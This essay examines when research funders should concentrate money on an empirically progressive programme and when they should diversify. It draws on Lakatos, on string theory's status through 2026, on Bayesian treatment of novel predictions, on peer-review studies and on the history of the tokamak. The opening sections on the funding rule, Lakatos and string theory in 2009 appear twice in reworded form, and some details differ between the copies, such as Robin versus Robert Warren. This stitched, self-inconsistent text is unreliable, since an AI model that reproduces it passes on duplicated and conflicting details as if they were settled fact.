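# When research funders should concentrate on a programme that is making empirical progress, and when they should keep diversifying

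## The funding rule and where it comes from

Agencies and foundations that fund scientific research often find several groups working on the same problem with incompatible ideas about how to solve it. They can spread their money over the rival approaches or give most of it to one. Philosophers of science, economists and decision theorists have all studied this choice. Johansson and Matsubara, two philosophers at Uppsala University, gave one short answer in the last pages of *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009). The paper is mostly about whether physicists have good reason to keep working on string theory, a much-disputed attempt at a single theory of all the forces of nature.

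The funding rule has three parts. While no programme in a field is making empirical progress, funders should support several. If one starts to make such progress, it is "to be expected and even recommended" that it gets most of the money. It keeps that share only "until it is again stuck" and has no new empirical results. Funders should then diversify again.

Johansson and Matsubara would give the leading programme "most funds", and they don't say what the rest is for. But a few lines later they point out that a new programme can only become progressive if some people take the risk of working on it while its prospects are dim. A reserve, meaning a share of the funds kept for programmes other than the leading one, is a way to pay those people. They claim only that the rule is "in general a reasonable strategy", and they reject the idea that philosophers can act as a jury over a science and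 tell researchers when to quit.

### The ideas behind it

"Empirical progress" is a technical term from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. His older colleague Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory once it fails a test. Lakatos objected that good scientists don't behave like that. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered something better, and Lakatos thought they were right to. He therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them.

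The shared assumptions are the hard core. In Newton's programme they are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, which on their own predict nothing observable in the night sky. To make a prediction, an astronomer has to add hypotheses about the planets' positions, masses and speeds. Lakatos called these hypotheses the protective belt because researchers change them, rather than the core, when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its computed path, for example, they look for another body pulling on it.

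A programme can survive almost any single failure this way, so Lakatos distinguished good programmes from bad by what their successive versions predict. A programme is theoretically progressive if its new versions predict facts that earlier versions and rival programmes did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true, so that each new theory "leads us to the actual discovery of some new fact" (Lakatos, quoted in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, 2025). For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and he was right. No rival theory could have given that prediction. A degenerating programme makes no successful new predictions, and its defenders only adjust it to findings made elsewhere. Degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and a progressive one can stall, meaning that it stops producing confirmed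 new predictions.

A funder can pay for a programme without believing in it. Philosophers separate acceptance, which is treating a theory as true, from pursuit, which is working on it or paying others to. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the distinction to Larry Laudan, who introduced it in 1977 to explain how it can be rational to work on a theory with less evidence than its competitors. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was well worth pursuing when most research still favoured acid as the cause and nobody had good grounds to accept the bacterial theory. Because diversifying requires only pursuit, a funder can sensibly pay for work on two theories that contradict each other, even though it would make no sense to accept both.

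In decision theory, exploitation means spending on the option that looks best now, and exploration means spending on others to learn whether they are better. Before any programme has confirmed predictions, there is little to exploit, so under the funding rule the funder explores. Once a leader emerges, the funder mostly exploits and uses the reserve for any remaining exploration. The balance is harder to strike when the funder knows less. A roulette player faces risk, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can justify any probabilities or even a full list of the options. Fundamental physics is close to that condition, since the right theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

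### String theory in 2009

String theory began around 1970 as an account of the strong nuclear force. In the theory, particles are different vibrations of tiny strings. Most physicists dropped it when a better theory of the strong force came along. They returned to it in the 1980s because one of the vibrations looks like a graviton, the hypothetical quantum of gravity, which made string theory a candidate for a theory of everything. It needs ten dimensions of spacetime, so string theorists suppose that six are curled up too small to see. By 2009 string theory had dominated fundamental physics for decades without yielding a new testable prediction, and critics such as the physicist Lee Smolin complained that it crowded out the alternatives.

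Johansson and Matsubara assessed string theory by four accounts of scientific method: logical positivism, Popper's, Thomas Kuhn's and Lakatos's. They found that only the strictest kind of positivist could reject it as unscientific or tell string theorists to stop. They thought Lakatos's account the best of the four, so their judgement under it matters most, but that judgement is inconsistent. In one place they call string theory degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. Their main evidence is the constants of nature, whose values string theorists had once hoped to derive from first principles. The derivation failed because it gave a vast number of possible combinations (one estimate is a 1 followed by 500 zeros), and some string theorists responded that all of the combinations exist, each in a universe of its own. Nothing in the hard core pointed to those universes, and adding them only after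 the mismatch is a sign of degeneration. A few pages later Johansson and Matsubara give a milder verdict, that string theory "has been theoretically progressive, but not empirically progressive".

The milder verdict does not use Lakatos's terms in his sense, and the paper acknowledges that the verdict rests on a "somewhat vague notion of development". For Lakatos, even theoretical progress requires predictions of new facts, and string theory had none that anyone could test. It did have a great deal of mathematical growth and one striking unification, in that gravity came out of a theory nobody had built to contain it. The discrepancy does not matter to a funder who follows the rule, because only confirmed predictions trigger the shift of money, and string theory had none on either reading.

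Lakatos advised replacing a degenerating programme with a progressive one, and he once remarked that foundations should refuse money to the degenerating kind. But Johansson and Matsubara could not find a progressive programme to replace string theory. Its main competitor, loop quantum gravity, aims only at a quantum account of gravity and does not try to unify the forces. Like string theory, it had no empirical successes. Lakatos had left no definite instructions for a field in which every programme lacks empirical progress, and the funding rule is an attempt to supply them. In 2009 the rule conflicted with how physicists were spending their time. The two philosophers agreed that string theory deserved pursuit, but they saw no good reason for most of the effort to go there, because "it isn't obviously superior to its competitors".

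Their reading of Lakatos is open to question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear that he always required a rival programme before people abandon an existing one. He considered Marxism plainly degenerate, and he seems to have thought that people could give it up without a progressive programme to replace it. If that is right, a funder may stop funding a failing programme without waiting for a better one.

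I think a bigger problem lies elsewhere.

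## The funding rule and where it comes from

Research funders often find several groups working on the same problem with incompatible approaches. They can spread their money across these approaches or give most of it to one. Philosophers of science, economists and decision theorists have all studied this choice. *String Theory and General Methodology* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009), a paper by two philosophers at Uppsala University, gives one short answer in its last pages. Most of the paper is about whether physicists have good reason to keep working on string theory, a much-disputed attempt at a single theory of all the forces of nature.

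The funding rule has three parts. While no programme in a field is making empirical progress, funders should support several. If one starts to make empirical progress, it is "to be expected and even recommended" that it gets most of the money. It keeps that share only "until it is again stuck" and has no new empirical results, and then funders should diversify again.

Under the rule, the leading programme gets "most funds". Johansson and Matsubara don't say what the rest is for, but a few lines later they point out that a new programme can only become progressive if some people take the risk of working on it while its prospects are dim. A reserve, meaning a share of the funds kept for programmes other than the leading one, could pay those people. Johansson and Matsubara claim only that the rule is "in general a reasonable strategy", and they reject the idea that philosophers can sit as a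 jury over a science and tell researchers when to quit.

### The ideas behind it

The technical term "empirical progress" comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. His older colleague Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory once it fails a test. Lakatos objected that good scientists don't behave like that. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's mechanics could not fully explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to. He therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them.

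The shared assumptions are the hard core. In Newton's programme, they are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws alone don't predict anything visible in the night sky, so astronomers have to add hypotheses about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. Lakatos called these hypotheses the protective belt, because when a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and leave the core alone. For example, if a planet strays from its computed path, they look for another body pulling on it.

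A programme can survive almost any single failure this way, so Lakatos instead judged programmes by what their successive versions predict. A programme is theoretically progressive if its new versions predict facts that earlier versions and rival programmes did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true, so that each new theory "leads us to the actual discovery of some new fact" (Lakatos, quoted in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, 2025). For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. No rival theory could have produced that prediction. A degenerating programme makes no successful new predictions, and its defenders only adjust it to fit findings made elsewhere. Degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and progressive ones can stall, meaning that they stop producing confirmed new predictions.

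A funder can pay for work on a programme without believing in it. Philosophers distinguish acceptance, which is treating a theory as true, from pursuit, which is working on it or paying others to. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) traces the distinction to Larry Laudan, who introduced it in 1977 to explain how it can be rational to work on a theory with less evidence behind it than its competitors have. For example, Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers was well worth pursuing when most research still favoured acid as the cause and nobody had good grounds to accept their idea. Diversifying requires only pursuit, so a funder can sensibly pay for work on two theories that contradict each other, even though accepting both would make no sense.

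Decision theorists call spending on the option that looks best now "exploitation", and spending on others to learn whether they are better "exploration". Before any programme has confirmed predictions, there is little to exploit, so under the funding rule the funder explores. Once a leader emerges, the funder mostly exploits, and the reserve pays for whatever exploration remains. How hard it is to balance the two depends on what the funder knows. A roulette player faces risk, where the outcomes and their probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can justify any probabilities, or even a full list of the options. Fundamental physics is close to this, since the right theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

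### String theory in 2009

String theory began around 1970 as an account of the strong nuclear force. It describes particles as different vibrations of tiny strings. Most physicists dropped it when a better theory of the strong force came along. They returned in the 1980s because one of the vibrations looks like a graviton, the hypothetical quantum of gravity, which made string theory a candidate for a theory of everything. It needs ten dimensions of spacetime, so string theorists suppose that six of them are curled up too small to see. By 2009 it had dominated fundamental physics for decades without yielding a new testable prediction, and critics such as the physicist Lee Smolin complained that it crowded out the alternatives.

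Johansson and Matsubara assessed string theory against four accounts of scientific method: logical positivism, Popper's, Thomas Kuhn's and Lakatos's. They found that only the strictest kind of positivist could reject it as unscientific or tell string theorists to stop. They thought Lakatos's account the best of the four, so how string theory fares under it matters most, but they waver on this. In one place they call string theory degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. Their main evidence is that string theorists had once hoped to derive the values of the constants of nature from first principles, but got a vast number of possible combinations instead (one estimate is a 1 followed by 500 zeros). Some string theorists responded that all of the combinations exist, each in a universe of its own. Nothing in the theory's hard core had suggested those universes, which were added afterwards to repair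 the mismatch. A few pages later, Johansson and Matsubara say more mildly that string theory "has been theoretically progressive, but not empirically progressive".

In the milder verdict, the two philosophers do not use Lakatos's terms in his sense, and they admit to relying on a "somewhat vague notion of development". Lakatos required predictions of new facts even for theoretical progress, and string theory had none that anyone could test. It did have a great deal of mathematical growth and one striking unification, since gravity came out of a theory that nobody had built to contain it. The difference in meaning does not matter to a funder who follows the rule, because the rule calls for shifting money only when predictions are confirmed, and string theory had no confirmed predictions on either reading.

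Lakatos's advice was to replace a degenerating programme with a progressive one, and he once remarked that foundations should refuse money to the degenerating kind. But this advice only works if there is a progressive programme to switch to, and Johansson and Matsubara could not find one. String theory's main competitor, loop quantum gravity, aims only at a quantum account of gravity and does not try to unify the forces. It had no empirical successes either. Lakatos had left no definite instructions for a field in which every programme lacks empirical progress, and the funding rule is an attempt to supply them. In 2009 the rule went against the way physicists were spending their time. Johansson and Matsubara agreed that string theory deserved pursuit, but they saw no good reason for most of the effort to go there, because "it isn't obviously superior to its competitors".

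Their reading of Lakatos is open to question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not clear that he always required a rival to be in place before people abandon a programme. He seems to have thought that people could give up Marxism, which he considered clearly degenerating, even if they had no progressive programme to replace it. If so, a funder may stop funding a failing programme without waiting for a better one.

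The funding rule also has a timing problem, which is harder to get around. Johansson and Matsubara follow the philosopher Ian Hacking in treating Lakatos's method as a guide for historians, who know how things turned out. They concede that scientists in the middle of a programme lack the information to judge their alternatives definitively. Funders lack it too. The rule uses a measure of past success to decide where next year's money goes, which works only if a programme that has lately been making confirmed predictions is likely to make more. Fischer raises the same problem for Laudan's advice to pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest, since the person deciding doesn't know whether the trend will continue.

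### Has its standing changed by 2026?

String theory is still the most popular candidate for a unified theory. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) calls its central prediction untestable because the strings are too small to detect, "probably ever". Even Dawid, a philosopher who defends the theory, says in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that nobody has tested the characteristic predictions of any theory of quantum gravity, or should expect to in the foreseeable future.

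The strongest claim to the contrary comes from cosmology. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and astronomers attribute this to dark energy, whose density never changes in the standard cosmological model. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to reconstruct the history of the expansion. Its 2024 and 2025 results, combined with other data, fit better if dark energy has thinned out by roughly 10% over the last several billion years. Some string theorists had already conjectured in 2018 that no consistent theory of quantum gravity permits a universe with constant, positive dark energy. This is one of the "swampland conjectures", which are proposed limits on which universes quantum gravity allows. In *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026) link the DESI results to these conjectures.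 They write of data "validating predictions from swampland conjectures" and of a possible "golden era of experimental string theory".

Lakatos asked for surprising predictions that come before the data, and this is one, but the data are not strong enough yet. The most robust figure, from DESI and the cosmic microwave background alone, is 3.1 sigma, a deviation that chance would produce about once in 500 tries if dark energy were constant. Particle physicists usually want 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, fell to about 3.2 when astronomers recalibrated one set of supernovae. Anchordoqui and Lüst themselves urge prudence until DESI's five-year data and other surveys are in. Andriot (2026), in *Dark energy from string theory*, notes that constant and varying dark energy are both compatible with the observations, depending on the starting model.

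Even if the signal holds up, it would be doubtful credit for string theory. Physicists were writing down models of varying dark energy in 1988 without using string theory, so rival theories could make the same prediction. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), physicists expect many of the swampland conjectures to hold beyond string theory, and could even use them to debunk it. String theorists had also pursued both possibilities, and until 2018 most of those working on dark energy were trying to build model universes in which it is constant. Andriot judges that none of these constructions is well controlled, meaning that nobody has shown the neglected corrections to be small. But if DESI had found no change, plenty of string theorists would still have had a model to point to.

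The fit to the data is also imperfect. In one model that Anchordoqui and Lüst favour, dark energy is a field that interacts with dark matter. The conjectures set lower limits on how steeply the field's energy falls (about 1.41) and how strongly the field affects dark matter (about 0.71). The best-fitting values are below both limits, and the value for the effect on dark matter is far below, at 0.05. Anchordoqui and Lüst answer that the limits hold only at extreme values of the field. For the steepness, they suggest a formula that meets the limit at those values and matches the data at less extreme ones. They may be right, but they changed the protective belt after seeing the data.

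The other recent news is theoretical, so it isn't empirical progress. In a "bootstrap" calculation, physicists start from general principles, such as that probabilities must add up to 1, make a few further assumptions, and work out which theories satisfy them all. Several groups have now shown that a basic formula of string theory is the only one that does. Wolchover reports that the most admired of these results, from January 2026, starts from ordinary field theory, though with a degree of symmetry not seen in nature. Clifford Cheung, who led some of this work, said that one calculation "can't verify the validity of string theory" and that experiment has to settle the matter (Physics World, *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics*).

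Dawid would give such considerations more weight. He argues that if physicists search for decades and find no convincing alternative to a theory, the theory becomes more probable even without tests, though never as secure as a well-confirmed one. A funder who agreed might concentrate on string theory today. But a failed search supports the theory only if people searched hard, which takes money, so the more a funder concentrates on one programme, the less support that programme gets from a lack of rivals.

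Those rivals have not pulled ahead. Oppenheim (2026) writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the main open problem of loop quantum gravity is still whether Einstein's theory comes out of it in the classical limit. Oppenheim was responding to a November 2026 paper, written with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, that claimed a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim, who works on a competing approach, had a group of AI agents list the known obstacles to the paper's method, and the paper overcomes one of the 21 they listed. So no programme in quantum gravity is empirically progressive, and a funder who follows the rule should keep diversifying.

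### The funder as investor

The argument for diversifying is an analogy. Johansson and Matsubara write that people who fund theoretical physics are in much the same situation as venture capitalists, who invest in young companies knowing that most will fail but not which ones. Venture capitalists therefore back several companies and count on one or two successes to cover the losses.

Research funders face much the same ignorance about which programmes will succeed. For years, only a few people worked on string theory, with little funding and far from what most physicists cared about. It then became mainstream within a short time.

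An investor owns part of the winner, and the returns pay for the losers. But a foundation that funds the right theory of quantum gravity gets no money back, and everybody else gets the theory for free. Each investor needs a portfolio because they gain nothing from another investor's winner, but a funder who just wants the discovery made gains as much from a programme that someone else paid for. So the field's money as a whole ought to be spread out, though a small foundation might do best to put everything into one approach that the large agencies neglect.

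Knowledge is also hard to value in money, whereas an investor's gains and losses are already in the same currency. Fischer asks whether there is a systematic way to relate what researchers learn to what funders spend, and regards this as a major challenge, especially for foundational work. Without one, it is unclear what it would mean for one success to make up for nine failures. The failures may not be total losses, either. String theory, for example, has been useful to pure mathematicians, whether or not it describes the world. Funders also lack the statistics that investors have. Thousands of companies have succeeded or failed, but there have been only a handful of serious programmes in quantum gravity, and none is finished.

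Johansson and Matsubara point out that rival programmes sometimes merge, as Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics did, and that string theory and loop quantum gravity may each contain part of the answer. Funders may therefore have reason to keep supporting the rivals when one programme pulls ahead, even though contradictory theories, unlike competing companies, cannot all succeed.

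Most importantly, the analogy as they give it supports only half of the rule. Not putting all the eggs in one basket is a reason to diversify, but they offer no separate argument for concentrating on a programme once it succeeds, beyond saying that it seems reasonable. Venture capitalists do put more money into companies that are doing well, so one could extend the analogy, but one would then have to show that early success in research predicts later success and that extra money makes the later success come sooner.

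To apply the rule, funders would also have to settle four questions. The first is what counts as progress, for example whether a 3-sigma hint is enough if it supports a conjecture that other theories may share. The second is how much money to shift, since "most funds" could mean 51% or 95%. The third is how long a stall has to last. Particle physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found no new fundamental particle since. As Fischer observes, the programme looks weak over that period but highly successful if one counts from the twentieth century. The fourth is how much to reserve for rival programmes while the leader is ahead, so that one of them can take over when the leader stalls.

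## How a funder can tell that a programme is making empirical progress

Confirmed predictions of new facts are rare, and people argue about which ones count. Funders usually have to rely on weaker signs, such as how fast a programme solves problems, what reviewers think of its proposals and how often its papers are cited.

### When a fact counts as new

Lakatos at first counted a fact as "new" if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. The return of Halley's comet easily passes this test. A funder can apply it by comparing the date the theory was proposed with the date the fact became known, but it gives an odd result for one of the most admired successes in physics.

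Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The gravity of the other planets explains most of this movement. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that some of it remained unexplained, and later measurements put this remainder at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein derived that figure from general relativity in November 1915. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years, so his result was not a new prediction by Lakatos's first test.

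In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos in London, proposed an amendment that Lakatos accepted: a fact is novel if the theory was not built to explain it. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the theory has no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit Mercury's orbit. The 43 arcseconds follow from the theory once the Sun's mass and the planet's orbit are put in, so Mercury counts as a success under Zahar's test.

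The amended test is fairer but harder to use, because the funder has to know how people arrived at the theory. Even Einstein's case is not clear-cut, because he used Mercury to choose between theories, though not to set any number in the one he chose. He had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, and one reason he dropped an earlier version of the theory was that it gave only 18 arcseconds when he and Michele Besso tried it in 1913. *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (Allan 2016) also mentions that Lakatos admitted historians can identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight. A funder who asks what the core was meant to explain may therefore get an account that the applicants put together afterwards.

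Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why novelty matters at all. Write H for "the programme is on the right track" and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a funder gives a programme a 0.2 probability of being on the right track. The programme's researchers predict a fact that has a 0.8 chance of turning up if they are on the right track and a 0.1 chance if they are not. If the fact turns up, the probability rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67.

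Now suppose everyone already knew the fact, and the researchers adjusted the protective belt until the theory fitted. The chance of a fit is still 0.8 if they are on the right track. But clever people with a flexible theory can often get a fit when they are wrong, so that chance might be 0.6. The new probability is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.48), or 0.25. The funder would need more than seven independent fits of this kind to raise the probability as much as the single successful prediction did. If that prediction had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 0.05.

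The difference comes entirely from the chance that the evidence would have turned up anyway (0.1 or 0.6). Dates and motives matter only as clues to that chance. This is why Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity even though the anomaly was already known, and why a forecast of varying dark energy is weak evidence for string theory if other theories allow it too. A funder can estimate the chance more directly by asking the programme's rivals, before the experiment, to write down how likely they think the predicted result is. If they say 60%, the funder should move little money after a success.

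### Signs of promise before confirmation

A funder who is still diversifying has to decide which programmes to include, and none of them has confirmed predictions yet. They could follow Laudan and go by how fast each programme is solving problems, since a field that moves fast probably has easy problems left. Fischer illustrates this with Dalton's atomic theory. When Dalton proposed it, chemists had a century of successful work behind the rival theory of elective affinities, which held that elements combine more readily with some substances than with others. Atomism had serious problems, but it implied that substances combine in fixed ratios, and chemists were soon working out atomic weights. On Laudan's view, they were right to join in while the older theory was still more acceptable.

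People who disagree about a programme, though, usually disagree about which problems matter, so they may count its solved problems differently. A new programme has no record to count. Fischer also notes that the speed depends on how many people are working. Suppose ten groups in one programme solve 20 problems a year and two groups in another solve 5. The first programme is four times as fast, but it solves only 2 problems per group, compared with 2.5 in the second. If the funder moves money to the first because of its higher total, the gap will widen and the decision will look right regardless of which idea is better.

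Laurie Anne Whitt's 1992 account, which Fischer considers the most complete of the early ones, added signs of promise that do not depend on a track record. One is a good analogy, such as Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Physicists understood the solar system well, so the comparison gave them definite quantities to measure. An analogy stops being a sign of promise once researchers have measured everything it suggests. Another sign is a workable plan for experiments.

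Fischer builds on the last of these. He argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to theories, and that a theory's promise depends on the promise of the experiments that could test it. Quantum gravity is the clearest case. With present technology, a collider that reached the energies where gravity matters to particles would need to be about 10 billion metres across, which Fischer compares to a tenth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A theory whose only distinctive predictions lie at those energies could not become empirically progressive on any realistic budget. In less extreme cases, a funder can ask how likely the effect is to exist, how likely the apparatus is to detect it if it does, how clear the signal would be and how much the experiment would cost.

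These estimates can also be wrong. For decades many particle physicists thought that the mass of the Higgs boson needed an explanation, because the standard theory produces it only if its parameters are very finely tuned. They inferred that new particles must exist at energies not far above the Higgs, within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) or its successors. That made the experiments look very promising, but the particles have not appeared. Rewarding testability also changes what theorists produce. Fischer cites a 2025 paper by King, who argues that the demand for testable models has pushed particle theorists towards narrow, complicated and ad hoc ones. A funder who pays for testable predictions will get many, mostly from theories that nobody had much reason to believe.

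### Support without tests

Dawid goes further and treats some signs of this kind as evidence that a theory is true. Besides the failed search for alternatives, he counts two others: the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and earlier theories in the same field that had these virtues later passed their tests. His favourite example is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and believed in for decades before they found it.

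In 2015, Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved that a failed search for alternatives can raise a theory's probability. The proof assumes, roughly, that a theory with fewer possible rivals is more likely to be right, and that a search is more likely to fail when there are fewer rivals to find. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the proof doesn't establish how big the effect is. Suppose it is equally likely that there are few alternatives or many, and that the theory has a 0.3 chance of being right if there are few and 0.1 if there are many, which makes its overall probability 0.2. If the problem is so hard that a search would fail 90% of the time with few alternatives and 60% of the time with many, a failed search raises the theory's probability only to 0.22. If the search was so thorough that it would have failed only 10% of the time with many alternatives, the probability rises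 to 0.28. With the earlier numbers, one confirmed prediction raised the theory's probability to 0.67.

The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to the whole idea in *Nature* in 2014, writing that physicists who exempt theories from testing undermine science. A more specific objection concerns the track record. Supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, would have explained the mass of the Higgs, and its supporters counted this strongly in its favour. Fischer describes how critics saw two shaky ideas supporting each other, and experimenters have still not found the partners. If the record includes cases like this one, the success of the Higgs is weaker evidence than Dawid needs.

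The philosopher Frank Cabrera takes a more conciliatory view in *String theory, non-empirical theory assessment, and the context of pursuit* (2021). He thinks both sides have confused reasons to believe a theory with reasons to work on it. It seems right for a funder to treat Dawid's arguments as reasons to work on a theory. They can justify giving a programme some of the money, but they are too weak to justify giving it most of it.

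### Review scores and citations

Funders mostly ask panels of scientists to score proposals. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well this works in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), using more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This held after controlling for the applicants' previous publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers were seeing something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

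Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016. They kept only the grants that had scored in the best 20%, because NIH budgets had become so tight that the real decisions were between proposals in that range. They found that scores within this group did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell a weak proposal from a strong one but can't reliably rank the strong ones, as a funder with little money needs them to do.

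The philosopher Jamie Shaw reviewed studies of this kind in 2022 and, according to Fischer, found that reviewers have some ability to predict success within about five years and none over longer periods. Shaw infers that all proposals are equally good bets in research without an urgent practical deadline. Fischer disagrees about the cause. He thinks prediction is easier when the need is well defined, because people can then break the work into steps and check each one, and harder when the aim may change. Under either explanation, the scores are least useful in foundational research.

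All of this evidence is also about single grants, but a funder deciding whether to back one programme over its rivals faces a different choice. Reviewers who work in the leading programme may well agree about which of its projects are good and still be wrong about the programme itself.

The studies also measure success largely by publications and citations. Both can rise without empirical progress, since a programme with more people produces more papers, and the authors cite each other. In December 2015, for example, two teams at the LHC reported a slight excess of photon pairs that might have come from an unknown particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on it within eight months. Anyone tracking citations would have seen one of the liveliest topics in physics, but the excess disappeared in August 2016, when more data were included. Career incentives add to the problem. Fischer cites Remco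 Heesen's argument that scientists gain more by publishing many results than by making sure that each is reproducible.

### The tokamak

Fusion researchers had a better-defined goal. To get power from fusion, they have to heat a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to around 100 million degrees and keep it hot long enough. They can hold it in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, but the field has to twist as it goes round. A stellarator produces the twist with external coils, while a tokamak uses an electric current in the plasma.

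The astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer invented the stellarator at Princeton in 1951. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) reports that he also described the principle of the tokamak in January 1952, but dismissed it in the same paragraph because the current could not run steadily and would probably make the plasma oscillate. Princeton's largest stellarator, Model C, started up in 1961 and was disappointing because its plasma escaped at about the rate given by the physicist David Bohm's formula. Under that formula, confinement gets worse as the plasma gets hotter, so fusion power was probably hopeless if the formula was a law of nature.

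In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, told a conference in Novosibirsk that tokamaks in Moscow had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and confined them for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. Princeton had never exceeded one million degrees or one thousandth of a second, according to *August 1968*, from ITER, the project building an international tokamak in France. Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that this was impossible and that the Russians must have measured "runaway" electrons, a small number of very fast particles that give a false impression of the rest.

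Others doubted the temperature of the ions, the heavier particles that fuse. The Soviet team had estimated it at about 4.5 million degrees from atoms escaping the plasma. They then checked it by counting the neutrons from fusion reactions and got 5 million, Artsimovich told Tuck and Lubkin (1969) in *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*. The agreement was encouraging, but the same people had made both measurements on their own machine.

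Artsimovich therefore invited a British team from the Culham laboratory to measure the electrons' temperature. Culham's physicists had spent five years developing a method that uses lasers. Electrons scatter the laser light and spread out its wavelengths, and faster electrons spread them more, so a few runaway electrons cannot be mistaken for a hot plasma. The team took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969 and had measured some 88 plasma shots by early August, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published that November, reported temperatures of up to 1 keV, or about 12 million degrees, which confirmed Artsimovich's claim.

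The earlier example shows how much such a check can matter. A confirmed prediction raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.67, assuming the observation was sound. If there is a 30% chance that the team would report the effect even when it is absent, the report raises the probability only to 0.37. A second measurement with the same flaw would leave it there, but if a second team confirms the effect by a method that would miss such an error only one time in ten, the probability rises to 0.61.

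Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT and two other institutions were proposing tokamaks before the British had finished their work. Physics Today reported the proposals in July 1969, in *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now*. They came after Artsimovich lectured in the US, though he was more cautious and told Tuck and Lubkin that he would advise the Americans to wait a year or two until the interpretation was certain. The usual account is instead that the British result converted the Americans overnight. ITER says Princeton decided "instantly" to turn Model C into a tokamak, and Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*, says sceptics became advocates just as fast.

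They did not wait, but their first steps were cheap. Princeton converted Model C in about six months and soon reproduced the Soviet results. This further check showed that the success did not depend on one machine in Moscow. Auditors at the US General Accounting Office (GAO) list a "Stellarator Modification III" at $766,000 that is almost certainly this conversion. The whole American programme cost $34.3 million in fiscal 1970. Three of the 13 major devices that the auditors counted from 1966 to 1972 were tokamaks, and together they cost about $4.3 million, less than a single machine of another type at Princeton.

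The large commitment came six years after Novosibirsk. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the research, called Oak Ridge's tokamak the most important single experiment of fiscal 1972. In July 1974 the commission's advisers decided to go ahead with a much bigger machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, and Physics Today (1974) named Gottlieb among the former sceptics who endorsed it. By then the Arab oil embargo had made energy research urgent, and Meade reports that the US fusion budget grew fifteenfold in ten years. The reactor accounted for 22% of American fusion spending between 1975 and 1997.

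The verification of the tokamak's success is hard to fault. An outside team checked the result by a different method, and a rival laboratory repeated it on another machine, before large funding followed. But the Americans did not establish why the stellarator had failed. By 1980 physicists thought the problem was Model C's plasma rather than the stellarator concept. The plasma was a very thin ring, which could not carry enough current to heat it well. Princeton's Harold Furth called it "simply too skinny" in Physics Today's *Garching shows stellarators may be good after all*. Removing the stellarator coils in 1969 had given engineers room to make the plasma almost three times as thick. The converted machine therefore differed from the old one in two ways at once, so its improvement was weaker evidence against stellarators than people assumed.

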